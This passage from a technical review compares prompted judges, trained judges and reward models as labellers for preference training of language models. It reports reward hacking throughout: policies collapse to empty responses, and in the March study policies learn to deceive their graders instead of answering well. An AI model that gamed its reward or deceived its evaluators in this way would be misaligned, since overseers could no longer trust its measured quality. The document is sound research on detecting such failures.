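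There seems to be no independent replication of the SELF-JUDGE results, although the training code is public. The repository, *SELF-JUDGE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), extends a widely used DPO trainer and includes scripts for both datasets. Other researchers have tested the same idea with newer models.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor, compares all its labellers under one training algorithm, which the 2024 study didn't do. It trains policies with GRPO and takes the reward for open-ended prompts from a conventional reward model, a separate trained judge, or the policy itself. The judge and the policy read all eight responses to a prompt together and write a score for each. To keep the policy's judgement accurate, *URPO* mixes preference data into its training throughout and rewards it for ranking the responses in that data correctly. For the first 100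 steps, the policy trains only on preference data and problems with checkable answers, before its own scores are used as rewards.

The table gives their AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, in per cent. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a harder version of the benchmark, and the grader here is GPT-4o, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Separate judge | Policy as judge |
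|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.6 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 14.5 | 28.3 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.8 | – | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 28.7 | – | 36.2 | 41.5 |

Using the policy as its own judge beat using a separate judge in all four cases, though three of the gaps were only about three points. The policy that judged itself also had more varied training because it learned directly from the preference data, so its better scores may not come from better labels.

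The reward model did worse than the separate judge in both cases where Lu and colleagues tested it, and training with it made the base model worse. This is better evidence for judges than anything in the 2024 study, because the algorithm was the same. But Lu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so reward hacking could explain the drop, and a conventional setup might have avoided it.

Their abstract also reports a RewardBench score of 85.2% alongside the 44.8%, compared with 83.6% for the separate judge. The 85.2% and the 44.8% come from models trained on different data mixes. The model that scored 85.2% was trained without open-ended prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval was only 31.4%. When trained without any preference data, the model scored 62.4% on RewardBench, not far above the untrained base model's 57.2%. Like SELF-JUDGE, the method still needs outside labels.

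In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own judgements performed nearly as well as when it was trained with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, on four sets of medical, scientific and research questions. This is surprising because Song and colleagues found that stronger verifiers help more. The method converts each judgement into a more detailed reward than a single verdict, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

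Sharing weights between the policy and the judge does not always help. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model to solve problems with checkable answers and reuses its attempts to teach it to judge and correct them, with gains on mathematical, reward-model and general benchmarks. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried a version of this on programming with a 3B model. After five rounds of ordinary GRPO, the model's score on a separate set of problems was unchanged at 79.6%. The version that also learned to compare and repair programs fell to 77.1% and drifted about 34 times as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, even though its pass rate on the training problems kept rising.

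The drop amounts to about four problems out of 164 in a single run, so the evidence for drift is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Judging was probably not the main cause, because the comparison task had a twentieth of the weight of the repair task and the reward came from running the programs, not from a judge. SELF-JUDGE is less exposed to this problem because its model learns to judge before the loop starts, and the copy that judges stays fixed.

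## Training with a separate judge or a reward model

The SELF-JUDGE experiments never used a reward model to label fresh responses for DPO. Guo and colleagues did so at about the same time, and the policy trained on their judge's labels easily beat the one trained on the reward model's. But the judge was probably much larger than the reward model, and the advantage disappeared with a small judge. Most later comparisons have a similar problem, because researchers who change the source of the labels usually also change the labeller's size, its training data or the training algorithm.

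### A large judge and a small reward model

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2, which Google trained in several sizes. The policy was PaLM 2-XS (extra small) and the judge was PaLM 2-L (large). On their main task, summarising Reddit posts, they compared four policies:

- Online DPO, with the judge labelling fresh pairs of summaries.
- Offline DPO, on an existing set of human preference pairs.
- RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the same human pairs.
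- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which works like RLHF except that a language model, here PaLM 2-L, labels the pairs used to fit the reward model.

Human raters saw a summary from each policy and picked the best. They chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The remaining 26% were ties.

The gap between online DPO and RLAIF is surprising because both policies learned from PaLM 2-L's preferences. But RLAIF used those preferences to train a reward model, then trained the policy with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. To separate the effects of these two differences, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the labeller. The new policy beat the RLAIF policy, so the algorithm explains part of the gap. But with Gemini Pro as the grader, the new policy won less than 30% of the time against the online DPO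 policy that PaLM 2-L had labelled directly.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to staleness, since the reward model was trained on older responses and had to label new ones. Another possible explanation is that the reward model was smaller than the judge. They don't give its size, but they followed the training procedures in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), where every reward model started from PaLM 2-XS. If theirs did too, the experiment compared an extra-small reward model with a large judge.

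### What happened with smaller judges

Guo and colleagues then repeated online DPO on the summaries with smaller judges. The table shows each resulting policy's win rate (%) against the earlier policies, as judged by Gemini Pro.

| Judge | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| PaLM 2-S | 87 | 47 | 52 | 64 |
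| PaLM 2-L | 95 | 82 | 82 | 87 |

With an XS judge, the same size as the policy, online DPO only tied with RLHF and lost to RLAIF. Human ratings were consistent with this. The policy trained with the XS judge averaged 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for RLHF, 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.95 for the policy trained with the large judge. Matching RLHF is still useful because the XS judge needed no human preference labels.

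The RLAIF column is the most relevant to the choice of labeller. RLAIF's reward model was probably also an XS model, but it was trained on labels from PaLM 2-L. The policy trained with this reward model beat the one trained with the XS judge, even though the judge's policy was trained with the better algorithm. If both had labelled pairs for online DPO, the reward model's policy would probably have won by more. Guo and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and win rates between three policies aren't always transitive, but the results suggest that a small reward model trained on a large judge's labels is a better labeller than a small prompted judge.

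The judges' accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested the same three model sizes on pairs of summaries for which human annotators had a clear preference. PaLM 2-XS agreed with the annotators on 62.7% of pairs, S on 73.8% and L on 78.0%. If the errors were independent, the S judge would need only about 38% more pairs than the L judge to give an equally clear signal. Yet replacing L with S cut the policy's win rate against RLAIF from 82% to 52%. The smaller judge may have made more systematic errors, or the accuracy gap may have been wider on the policy's own summaries, which were probably closer to each other in quality than those in the test pairs.

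A weak judge can still improve a stronger policy. In a helpfulness test, Guo and colleagues trained a PaLM 2-S policy with the XS judge. The policy beat its starting model 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With the large judge, these figures rose to 92% and 89%.

### Did longer responses explain the result?

Online DPO produced much longer responses than the other methods, which could have raised its ratings. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and compared the human ratings at similar lengths. Online DPO still had the highest ratings.

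This makes it unlikely that length explains the whole advantage, but grouping by length is an imperfect control. A policy that usually writes short summaries may write long ones mainly for complicated posts, which are harder to summarise well. Its long summaries would then get lower ratings for reasons unrelated to the training method.

### Removing the reward model from RLAIF

Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a comparison that kept the labeller's size the same. They began by comparing human labels (RLHF) with labels from PaLM 2-L (RLAIF), using an XS reward model and the same reinforcement learning method for both. People preferred the RLHF policy's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the RLAIF policy's 71% of the time. The figures for helpful dialogue were 64% and 63%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses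 harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. Replacing human labels with PaLM 2-L's therefore did no measurable harm on these tasks.

Using PaLM 2-XS as the labeller lowered the summary policy's win rate over the starting model only from 71% to 68%, although its labels were much less accurate. The judge's size mattered far more in online DPO. Perhaps an XS reward model can't reproduce most of a large judge's knowledge, in which case some of the benefit of better labels would be lost.

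Direct-RLAIF removes the reward model. The labeller gives each new response a score from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward. This score is the average of the ten possible values, weighted by the probability the labeller gives to each. A labeller split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives 7.5, a finer distinction than whole numbers allow.

When PaLM 2-XS was the labeller for both policies, people preferred the direct-RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model loses information when it learns from the labels and becomes stale as the policy changes.

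A third possible reason is that the reward model had worse labels to learn from. It learned from the labeller's choices between pairs of summaries, while direct-RLAIF used the labeller's scores for single summaries. PaLM 2-XS may have been better at scoring summaries than at choosing between them, where it was not much better than chance. The smaller labellers also had more position bias when choosing. Fitting a reward model to the scores would test this, but the study didn't try it. It also didn't test a pairwise judge during training, so the result favours using a language model directly but doesn't show that comparisons are the best way to use it.

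### Scores or choices?

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge's scores are better training labels than its choices. The paper tested ten language models on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model scored responses separately and also chose between them. The scores agreed with human preferences more often than the choices did in all 28 comparisons that could be made. For Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the judge later used for training, scores agreed with people on 75.0% of the summary pairs and choices on 71.4%.

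Position bias explains some of this. Qwen2-72B-Instruct chose the better summary 85% of the time when it came second, but only 58% of the time when it came first. He et al. averaged the accuracy in the two orders, which still counts every mistake caused by position. Averaging the judge's probabilities before choosing a winner, as Guo et al. did, would have cancelled some of those mistakes. The scores may also have had an advantage. They were ratings from 1 to 10, so many pairs probably tied, and the paper gives no rule for counting ties. If ties were left out, the test of scores would have excluded many of the hardest pairs, which the test of choices still included.

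He and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the policy in their training experiments. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model, as graded by GPT-4-Turbo. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, much like GRPO.

| Labels | Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness response length (characters) |
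|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 | 275 |
| Judge's choices | Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 654 |
| Judge's scores | PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 | 185 |
| Judge's scores | RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 379 |
| Judge's scores | Imitating the best of four | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 502 |
| Judge's scores | Direct Advantage Regression | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 362 |

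Direct Advantage Regression did best on all three tasks. But the algorithm made a much bigger difference than the type of label. With the judge's scores, the win rate on summaries ranged from 66% to 98%, depending on the algorithm. On every task, RLOO trained on scores came within two points of online DPO trained on choices, though its responses to the helpfulness prompts were much shorter.

The details of the winning method also make it doubtful that the extra information in the scores was responsible. Direct Advantage Regression samples four responses to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate them, giving each one the weight

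w = min( 20, (π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))^0.1 · e^(A/0.05) ).

Here A is how far the response's score is above or below the average of the four, after normalisation across the batch, and π is the policy that wrote the response. The ratio reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely since training began. If the ratio is 1, a response with A at 0.15 gets a weight of about 20, the maximum, and one with A at −0.15 gets about 0.05. Almost every response that scores clearly above average therefore gets the maximum weight, and the policy learns little from the rest. A response that scores 10 usually gets the same weight as one that scores 8, so the method discards most of the fine detail that scores are supposed to provide.

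This also explains why imitating the best of four responses did equally well on summaries. He et al. report that the methods using scores needed three to five times fewer labels than online DPO, but they trained Direct Advantage Regression and RLOO at twice DPO's learning rate. The study compares two ways of using a judge but has no run in which a reward model replaces the judge under otherwise equal conditions.

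### Newer judges and reward models

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent labellers. Its judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial, normally treating length and formatting as immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each one and gives a verdict. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a correct verdict depended on how well the differences and criteria matched a reference list, so a lucky guess received little reward.

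To see whether better judging led to better policies, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on labels from several sources. The table shows win rates in per cent for the main sources, and the last column corrects for response length.

| Labeller | Type | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-RM | Reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
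| ArmoRM | Reward model | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge, scoring single responses | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RubricRM | Trained judge | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RIGHTDIFF-4B | Trained judge | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| RIGHTDIFF-8B | Trained judge | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

The best trained judge beat the best reward model by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The paper gives no error bars, and gaps that small could come from the choice of test questions. The two reward models differed from each other by more, 3.4 to 7.2 points, so choosing a good labeller of either type mattered more here than choosing between a judge and a reward model.

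GPT-4o's labels made the policy worse on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o scored each response separately instead of comparing the two, so this result doesn't show that prompted judges are poor labellers in general. But it is evidence against a general rule that scoring responses works better than choosing between them. Direct-RLAIF used the probabilities of all ten scores, which may have helped it avoid ties.

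Accuracy on RewardBench again predicted the results poorly. ArmoRM scored 90.4%, the highest of the labellers tested, and RubricRM scored 82.7%. But the policy trained on RubricRM's labels beat the one trained on ArmoRM's by more than nine points on AlpacaEval. On RM-Bench, the two labellers ranked in the same order as their policies, with RubricRM at 70.0% and ArmoRM at 67.7%.

The labellers in this experiment also differed in their base models and training data. Chen and colleagues don't say which model wrote the responses, so the pairs may not have been on-policy. A labeller that works well on such pairs could still have weaknesses that a policy would learn to exploit during online training.

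### When the policy collapses

Online training did expose such weaknesses in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. They mainly studied how to select pairs, but they also ran online DPO with three reward models and with pairwise judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Their win rates can't be used to compare labellers, because each labeller graded the policy it had trained. They also measured how much each policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks, which doesn't depend on the labeller's grading.

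The table shows the average percentage-point change on harmlessness prompts over three runs, with pairs chosen at random. Among the reward models, DeBERTa is small and older, Beaver comes from a safety project, and Skywork is newer and has 8 billion parameters.

| Policy | DeBERTa | Beaver | Skywork | GPT-5-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.3 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
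| Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −9.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The largest drops varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. In one collapse, Gemma-2B's average response to 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to zero by step 500. Meanwhile, its win rate as scored by Beaver, the reward model used to train it, rose above 70%. In another case, a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a claim about an election.

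Skywork did as well as the GPT-5-mini judge on harmlessness, but policies trained with it lost around 10 points on average on UltraFeedback prompts. Each of the three reward models had an average drop of more than nine points in at least one reported setting. No setting with a GPT-5 judge had an average drop of more than 0.1 points.

This is some evidence that a strong judge is harder to exploit than a reward model, and a judge that reads both responses should easily reject an empty one. But the runs with GPT-5 judges trained a larger policy on UltraFeedback, and their standard settings had a learning rate one fifth as high. A lower learning rate could by itself prevent a collapse. Stable benchmark scores also don't show that a policy's responses got better.

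### Would imitating a strong model work just as well?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI feedback is needed. At the time, developers commonly fine-tuned a model on responses from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage improved results, but the gain might have come from GPT-4 being more capable than GPT-3.5 and not from learning through preferences.

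*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* compares two ways of training several base models on the same prompts. The first used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses to a tenth of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The second used only supervised fine-tuning, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. For most base models, feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better. When the feedback method also started from GPT-4's responses, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as the source of both responses and preferences. The same model supplied the preferences and graded the trained models, which should have favoured the feedback method.

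Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a policy chooses among 100 actions of differing quality. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the student's own choices, because those pairs had the same coverage problem, with hardly any good actions among them.

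The objection is strongest when a developer has access to a much better model and may train on its responses. The large-judge experiments by Guo and colleagues fit this description. They used PaLM 2-L to label an XS policy's summaries but didn't test how well the policy would have done by imitating PaLM 2-L's own summaries. Imitation, which is simpler, might therefore have produced some of the online DPO policy's improvement over its starting model.

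Imitation of a stronger model can't explain gains from a labeller that is no stronger than the policy. In direct-RLAIF's test on helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained policy's responses 66% of the time. The PaLM 2-S policy also improved with an XS judge. Neither experiment was designed as a reply to Sharma and colleagues, but in both cases there was no better model to imitate. Developers of the most capable models don't have one either.

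The training data also differed from the on-policy data discussed here. Each pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, and the pairs stayed fixed during DPO. Sharma and colleagues chose this mix because it worked better than two responses from the fine-tuned model. Since online training often does much better than training on fixed pairs, fresh feedback might have helped more. None of the studies in this section includes the run needed to settle this, which is online training that starts from a model already trained on the judge's own responses.

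### Refreshing the reward model

All the reward models in these experiments stayed frozen while the policy trained. An alternative is to refit the reward model on the policy's latest responses, as Anthropic did in its early RLHF project. Guo et al. and Lee, Phatale et al. both mention this option but did not test it.

Refreshing the reward model should help most against the kind of failure that Oh and colleagues observed. If a policy starts to write empty responses, a new batch of labels would mark them as worse, and the retrained reward model could learn to give them low scores. A large judge could label a sample of responses, and the reward model could score the rest.

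Without such a run, the existing comparisons can't show how much of a reward model's disadvantage comes from staleness. Staleness may not always be decisive, since the XS judge could assess each new response without relying on old preference data, yet the policy trained with it still lost to the one trained with RLAIF's frozen reward model.

The table lists the main comparisons and the differences that make them hard to interpret.

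| Study | Labels compared | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2-L judge and RLAIF's reward model, both with online DPO | Probably the labeller's size | The reward model's policy won under 30% |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2-XS judge and RLAIF's reward model | Training algorithm; the reward model learned from PaLM 2-L | The judge's policy won 41% |
| Lee, Phatale and colleagues | PaLM 2-XS directly and a reward model trained on its labels | Scores or choices | The direct policy won 60% |
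| He and colleagues | A judge's scores and its choices | Training algorithm and, for some methods, learning rate | RLOO on scores roughly tied with online DPO on choices; Direct Advantage Regression did best |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward models, a prompted judge and trained judges | Base models, training data, scores or choices | The best trained judge and best reward model were close; the prompted judge did worst on AlpacaEval |
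| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 judges | Policy size in some runs, possibly learning rate | Large average accuracy drops occurred only with reward models |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4's own responses | Training algorithm; the preference runs started from GPT-3.5's responses | Imitating GPT-4 matched or beat learning from its preferences |

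## Whether reasoning before the verdict trains a better policy

A reasoning judge may write a thousand tokens before its verdict. This reasoning often makes it more accurate on fixed pairs, but that accuracy poorly predicts how well a judge trains a policy. Two 2026 studies trained policies with reasoning judges and with verdict-only judges, and their results seem to conflict. In the March study, policies trained by verdict-only judges hacked their reward, while some reasoning judges trained policies that scored highly. In the October study, verdict-only judges usually trained the higher-rated policy.

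### The gold-evaluator design

Both studies had to grade policies many times during training, and people are too slow and expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human labellers. The strong model in such an experiment is the gold evaluator, and it has two jobs:

1. The gold evaluator labels a set of responses.
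2. Weaker reward models or judges learn from those labels.
3. Each weaker model trains a policy.
4. The gold evaluator grades the policy at intervals.

If the weaker model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the weaker model's errors in predicting the gold evaluator's preferences. Detecting this with human labels would require a new round of labelling at every interval.

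Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them. As a policy trained against one of these smaller models, its gold score first rose and then fell. The same thing happened without any training, when the smaller model just picked the best of n responses. In that case the gold score followed a simple formula:

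R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the picked responses and the policy's ordinary ones, α measures the early gains, and β measures the damage from the smaller model's mistakes. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak score and the value of d where it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

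Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold-score curve but made the score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learners of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### A gold evaluator that reasons

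In the March study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. It is an open-weight reasoning model whose written reasoning anyone can read. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers avoided a Qwen3 gold evaluator because it might have favoured judges from its own family.

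Most of the judges scored one response at a time, from 0 to 9. The verdict-only judges learned to output the gold evaluator's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning and score, then trained with reinforcement learning, where the reward shrank with the squared error of their score. This second stage mostly fixed malformed output, which had spoiled 5% to 10% of judgements. The judges then supplied the rewards for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

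Every policy trained by a verdict-only judge hacked its reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with their 14B judge, and it didn't prevent the fall either.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the high-scoring policies had learned to deceive the graders instead of answering well. The gold scores therefore show how faithfully a judge conveyed the gold evaluator's preferences, but are weak evidence of whether the policies became more useful.

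The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Size | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Verdict-only, given the gold evaluator's criteria for each prompt | 14B | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 4B | 85.1 | Showed similar reward hacking |
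| Reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 8B | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, imitating about 43 tokens of gold reasoning | 8B | 79.9 | Showed more severe hacking than with 200 tokens |
| Same, about 200 tokens | 8B | 86.0 | Better, but below the 982-token judge on average |
| Same, about 982 tokens | 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, imitating the gold evaluator at full length | 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |

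Agreement with the gold evaluator explains very little of the variation in the last column. The verdict-only judge with written criteria agreed with the gold evaluator slightly more often than the best reasoning judge, but policies trained with it still hacked it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning produced high-scoring policies.

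Reasoning alone is not enough. Judges that developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning, without examples from the gold evaluator, failed in the same way as verdict-only judges. An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge produced only small gains. Size also matters, because policies trained by a 1.7B reasoning judge got worse over time, though less severely than those trained by a verdict-only judge of the same size.

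The effect of reasoning length is harder to interpret. Longer reasoning went with better gold scores, but the 43-token judge also had fewer training examples (about 125,000, against about 165,000 for the others) and was much less accurate. It may have failed because of its low accuracy rather than its short reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairwise judges, which matter more for DPO. They used Qwen3-8B as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, and trained no other policies this way because pairwise judging took far more computation. These are the judges' accuracies against the gold evaluator's choices, in per cent:

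| Pairwise judge | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 79.8 | 90.0 |
| Reasoning | 85.0 | 94.8 |

The results followed the same pattern. Training with the verdict-only judge led to reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge produced high gold scores. If the verdict-only judge's mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 90% would shrink the differences between responses' win rates by only a fifth. A collapse therefore suggests that the mistakes were systematic, or that the policy moved to responses that the judge got wrong far more often.

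### A gold evaluator that gives only a verdict

The October study, by Raychev and colleagues, used online DPO on creative writing. Its gold evaluator was a verdict-only judge, Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 21,800 further pairs, from which the smaller judges learned.

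All the judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The verdict-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold evaluator's choices. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict and no example reasoning to imitate. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size.

The policies' ratings came out the other way round. Raychev and colleagues had the gold evaluator compare stories from different policies and checkpoints, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A policy rated Δ points above another should win a comparison with probability

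P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The table shows how far the verdict-only judge's policy was ahead of the reasoning judge's at each one's highest point.

| Policy size | Judge size | Verdict-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
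| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge won in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Under the formula, a 126-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons. They don't include variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

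The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, against 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges. In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating dropped from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Bigger policies peaked sooner under a 4B reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B one. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

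Training a judge for too long can make it worse at training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. This is one comparison and could be luck, though it fits the broader pattern. The last steps of training may have taught the judge habits that work on Reddit stories but fail on stories the policy writes.

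Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak gold rating was 1488 under a 4B verdict-only judge, 1549 under an 8B one, and 1719 under a 14B one. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, with the policy peaking at 1507 under the 8B judge but 1451 under the 14B judge. In a fit across all settings, based on the average of each run's five best checkpoints, each doubling of judge size was associated with about 136 more points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges.

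The stories themselves give good reason to doubt that a high gold rating meant good writing. When a 4B policy was trained with a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of its stories at its peak opened with the same line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching run with a reasoning judge.

Raychev and colleagues then had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare the two kinds of policy at their peaks, on 40 prompts with 4B judges and 40 with 14B judges. It preferred the verdict-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 with the 4B judges and 25 with the 14B ones). They call this inconclusive, since the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 63%. But the gold ratings for the same two settings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80. The comparison therefore doesn't show which policy wrote better stories, but it does suggest that most of the gold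 evaluator's large preference was specific to that evaluator. Noise in Qwen3-235B's judgments would also pull the result toward an even split, and it was shown each pair in only one order.

### Did the winning judge simply resemble the gold evaluator?

The studies differ in their writing tasks, training algorithms and run lengths, and any of these might explain the conflict. A more promising explanation seems to be that the winning judge in each study had the same format as the gold evaluator and had learned from its full output, which was reasoning and a score for gpt-oss-120b but only a letter for the story evaluator. Neither study tested this explanation, so it is an inference from their results.

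| Judge | Gold evaluator reasons (Liu and colleagues) | Gold evaluator gives only a verdict (Raychev and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, fine-tuned on gold verdicts | Policies hacked the reward | Higher peak in seven of eight settings |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning without gold reasoning | Policies hacked the reward | Lower peak in seven of eight settings |
| Reasoning, trained on gold reasoning | High gold scores with 4B and 8B judges that imitated full-length reasoning | Not possible, as there was no reasoning to imitate |

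Compared this way, the two studies conflict much less. Reasoning judges trained without the gold evaluator's reasoning did comparatively badly in both, and the October study had no judges of the kind that did well in March. Only the verdict-only judges had substantially different results across the two studies, and they did well in the one where the gold evaluator also gave only verdicts.

A shared format could matter on responses unlike the judge's training data, where the judge's verdicts depend on biases that its training labels never tested. A judge that reaches its verdicts in the same way as the gold evaluator may have similar biases, so its mistakes are less likely to lower the gold score. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that fine-tuned judges drift back toward their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. Since their judges and gold evaluator were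 all Qwen3 models, part of the verdict-only advantage could come from shared preferences. They suggest comparing the gold evaluator with its untuned parent on early and late responses, but haven't done so.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Qwen3-235B belongs to the same family and gave its verdicts without reasoning, so if only format and family mattered, it should also have favoured the verdict-only judges' policies, but it showed no clear preference. Perhaps the similarity that matters is narrower and comes from fine-tuning on the same sort of labels in the same way. "Comparatively badly" also covers a wide range. In the March study, policies trained by judges without gold reasoning had poor gold scores, while in the October study, the 8B reasoning judge's policy came within about 40 points of its rival.

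One of the October results doesn't test the idea. A 4B judge trained to imitate reasoning from Qwen3-32B reached only 64.7% accuracy on fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% when trained with GRPO. But the reasoning came from the ordinary Qwen3-32B, while the gold evaluator was a fine-tuned version that wrote no reasoning, so the judge was imitating a model whose preferences differed from those it had to predict.

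A direct test would change only the gold evaluator. Researchers could train a reasoning version on the same Reddit votes, have it relabel the same stories, and train the reasoning judges on its rationales. If the reasoning judges then produced the higher-rated policies, the verdict-only judges' earlier advantage probably came from their resemblance to the original gold evaluator. If the verdict-only judges still produced the higher-rated policies, the cause would have to be something about creative writing or online DPO.

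### Do better reasons train better policies?

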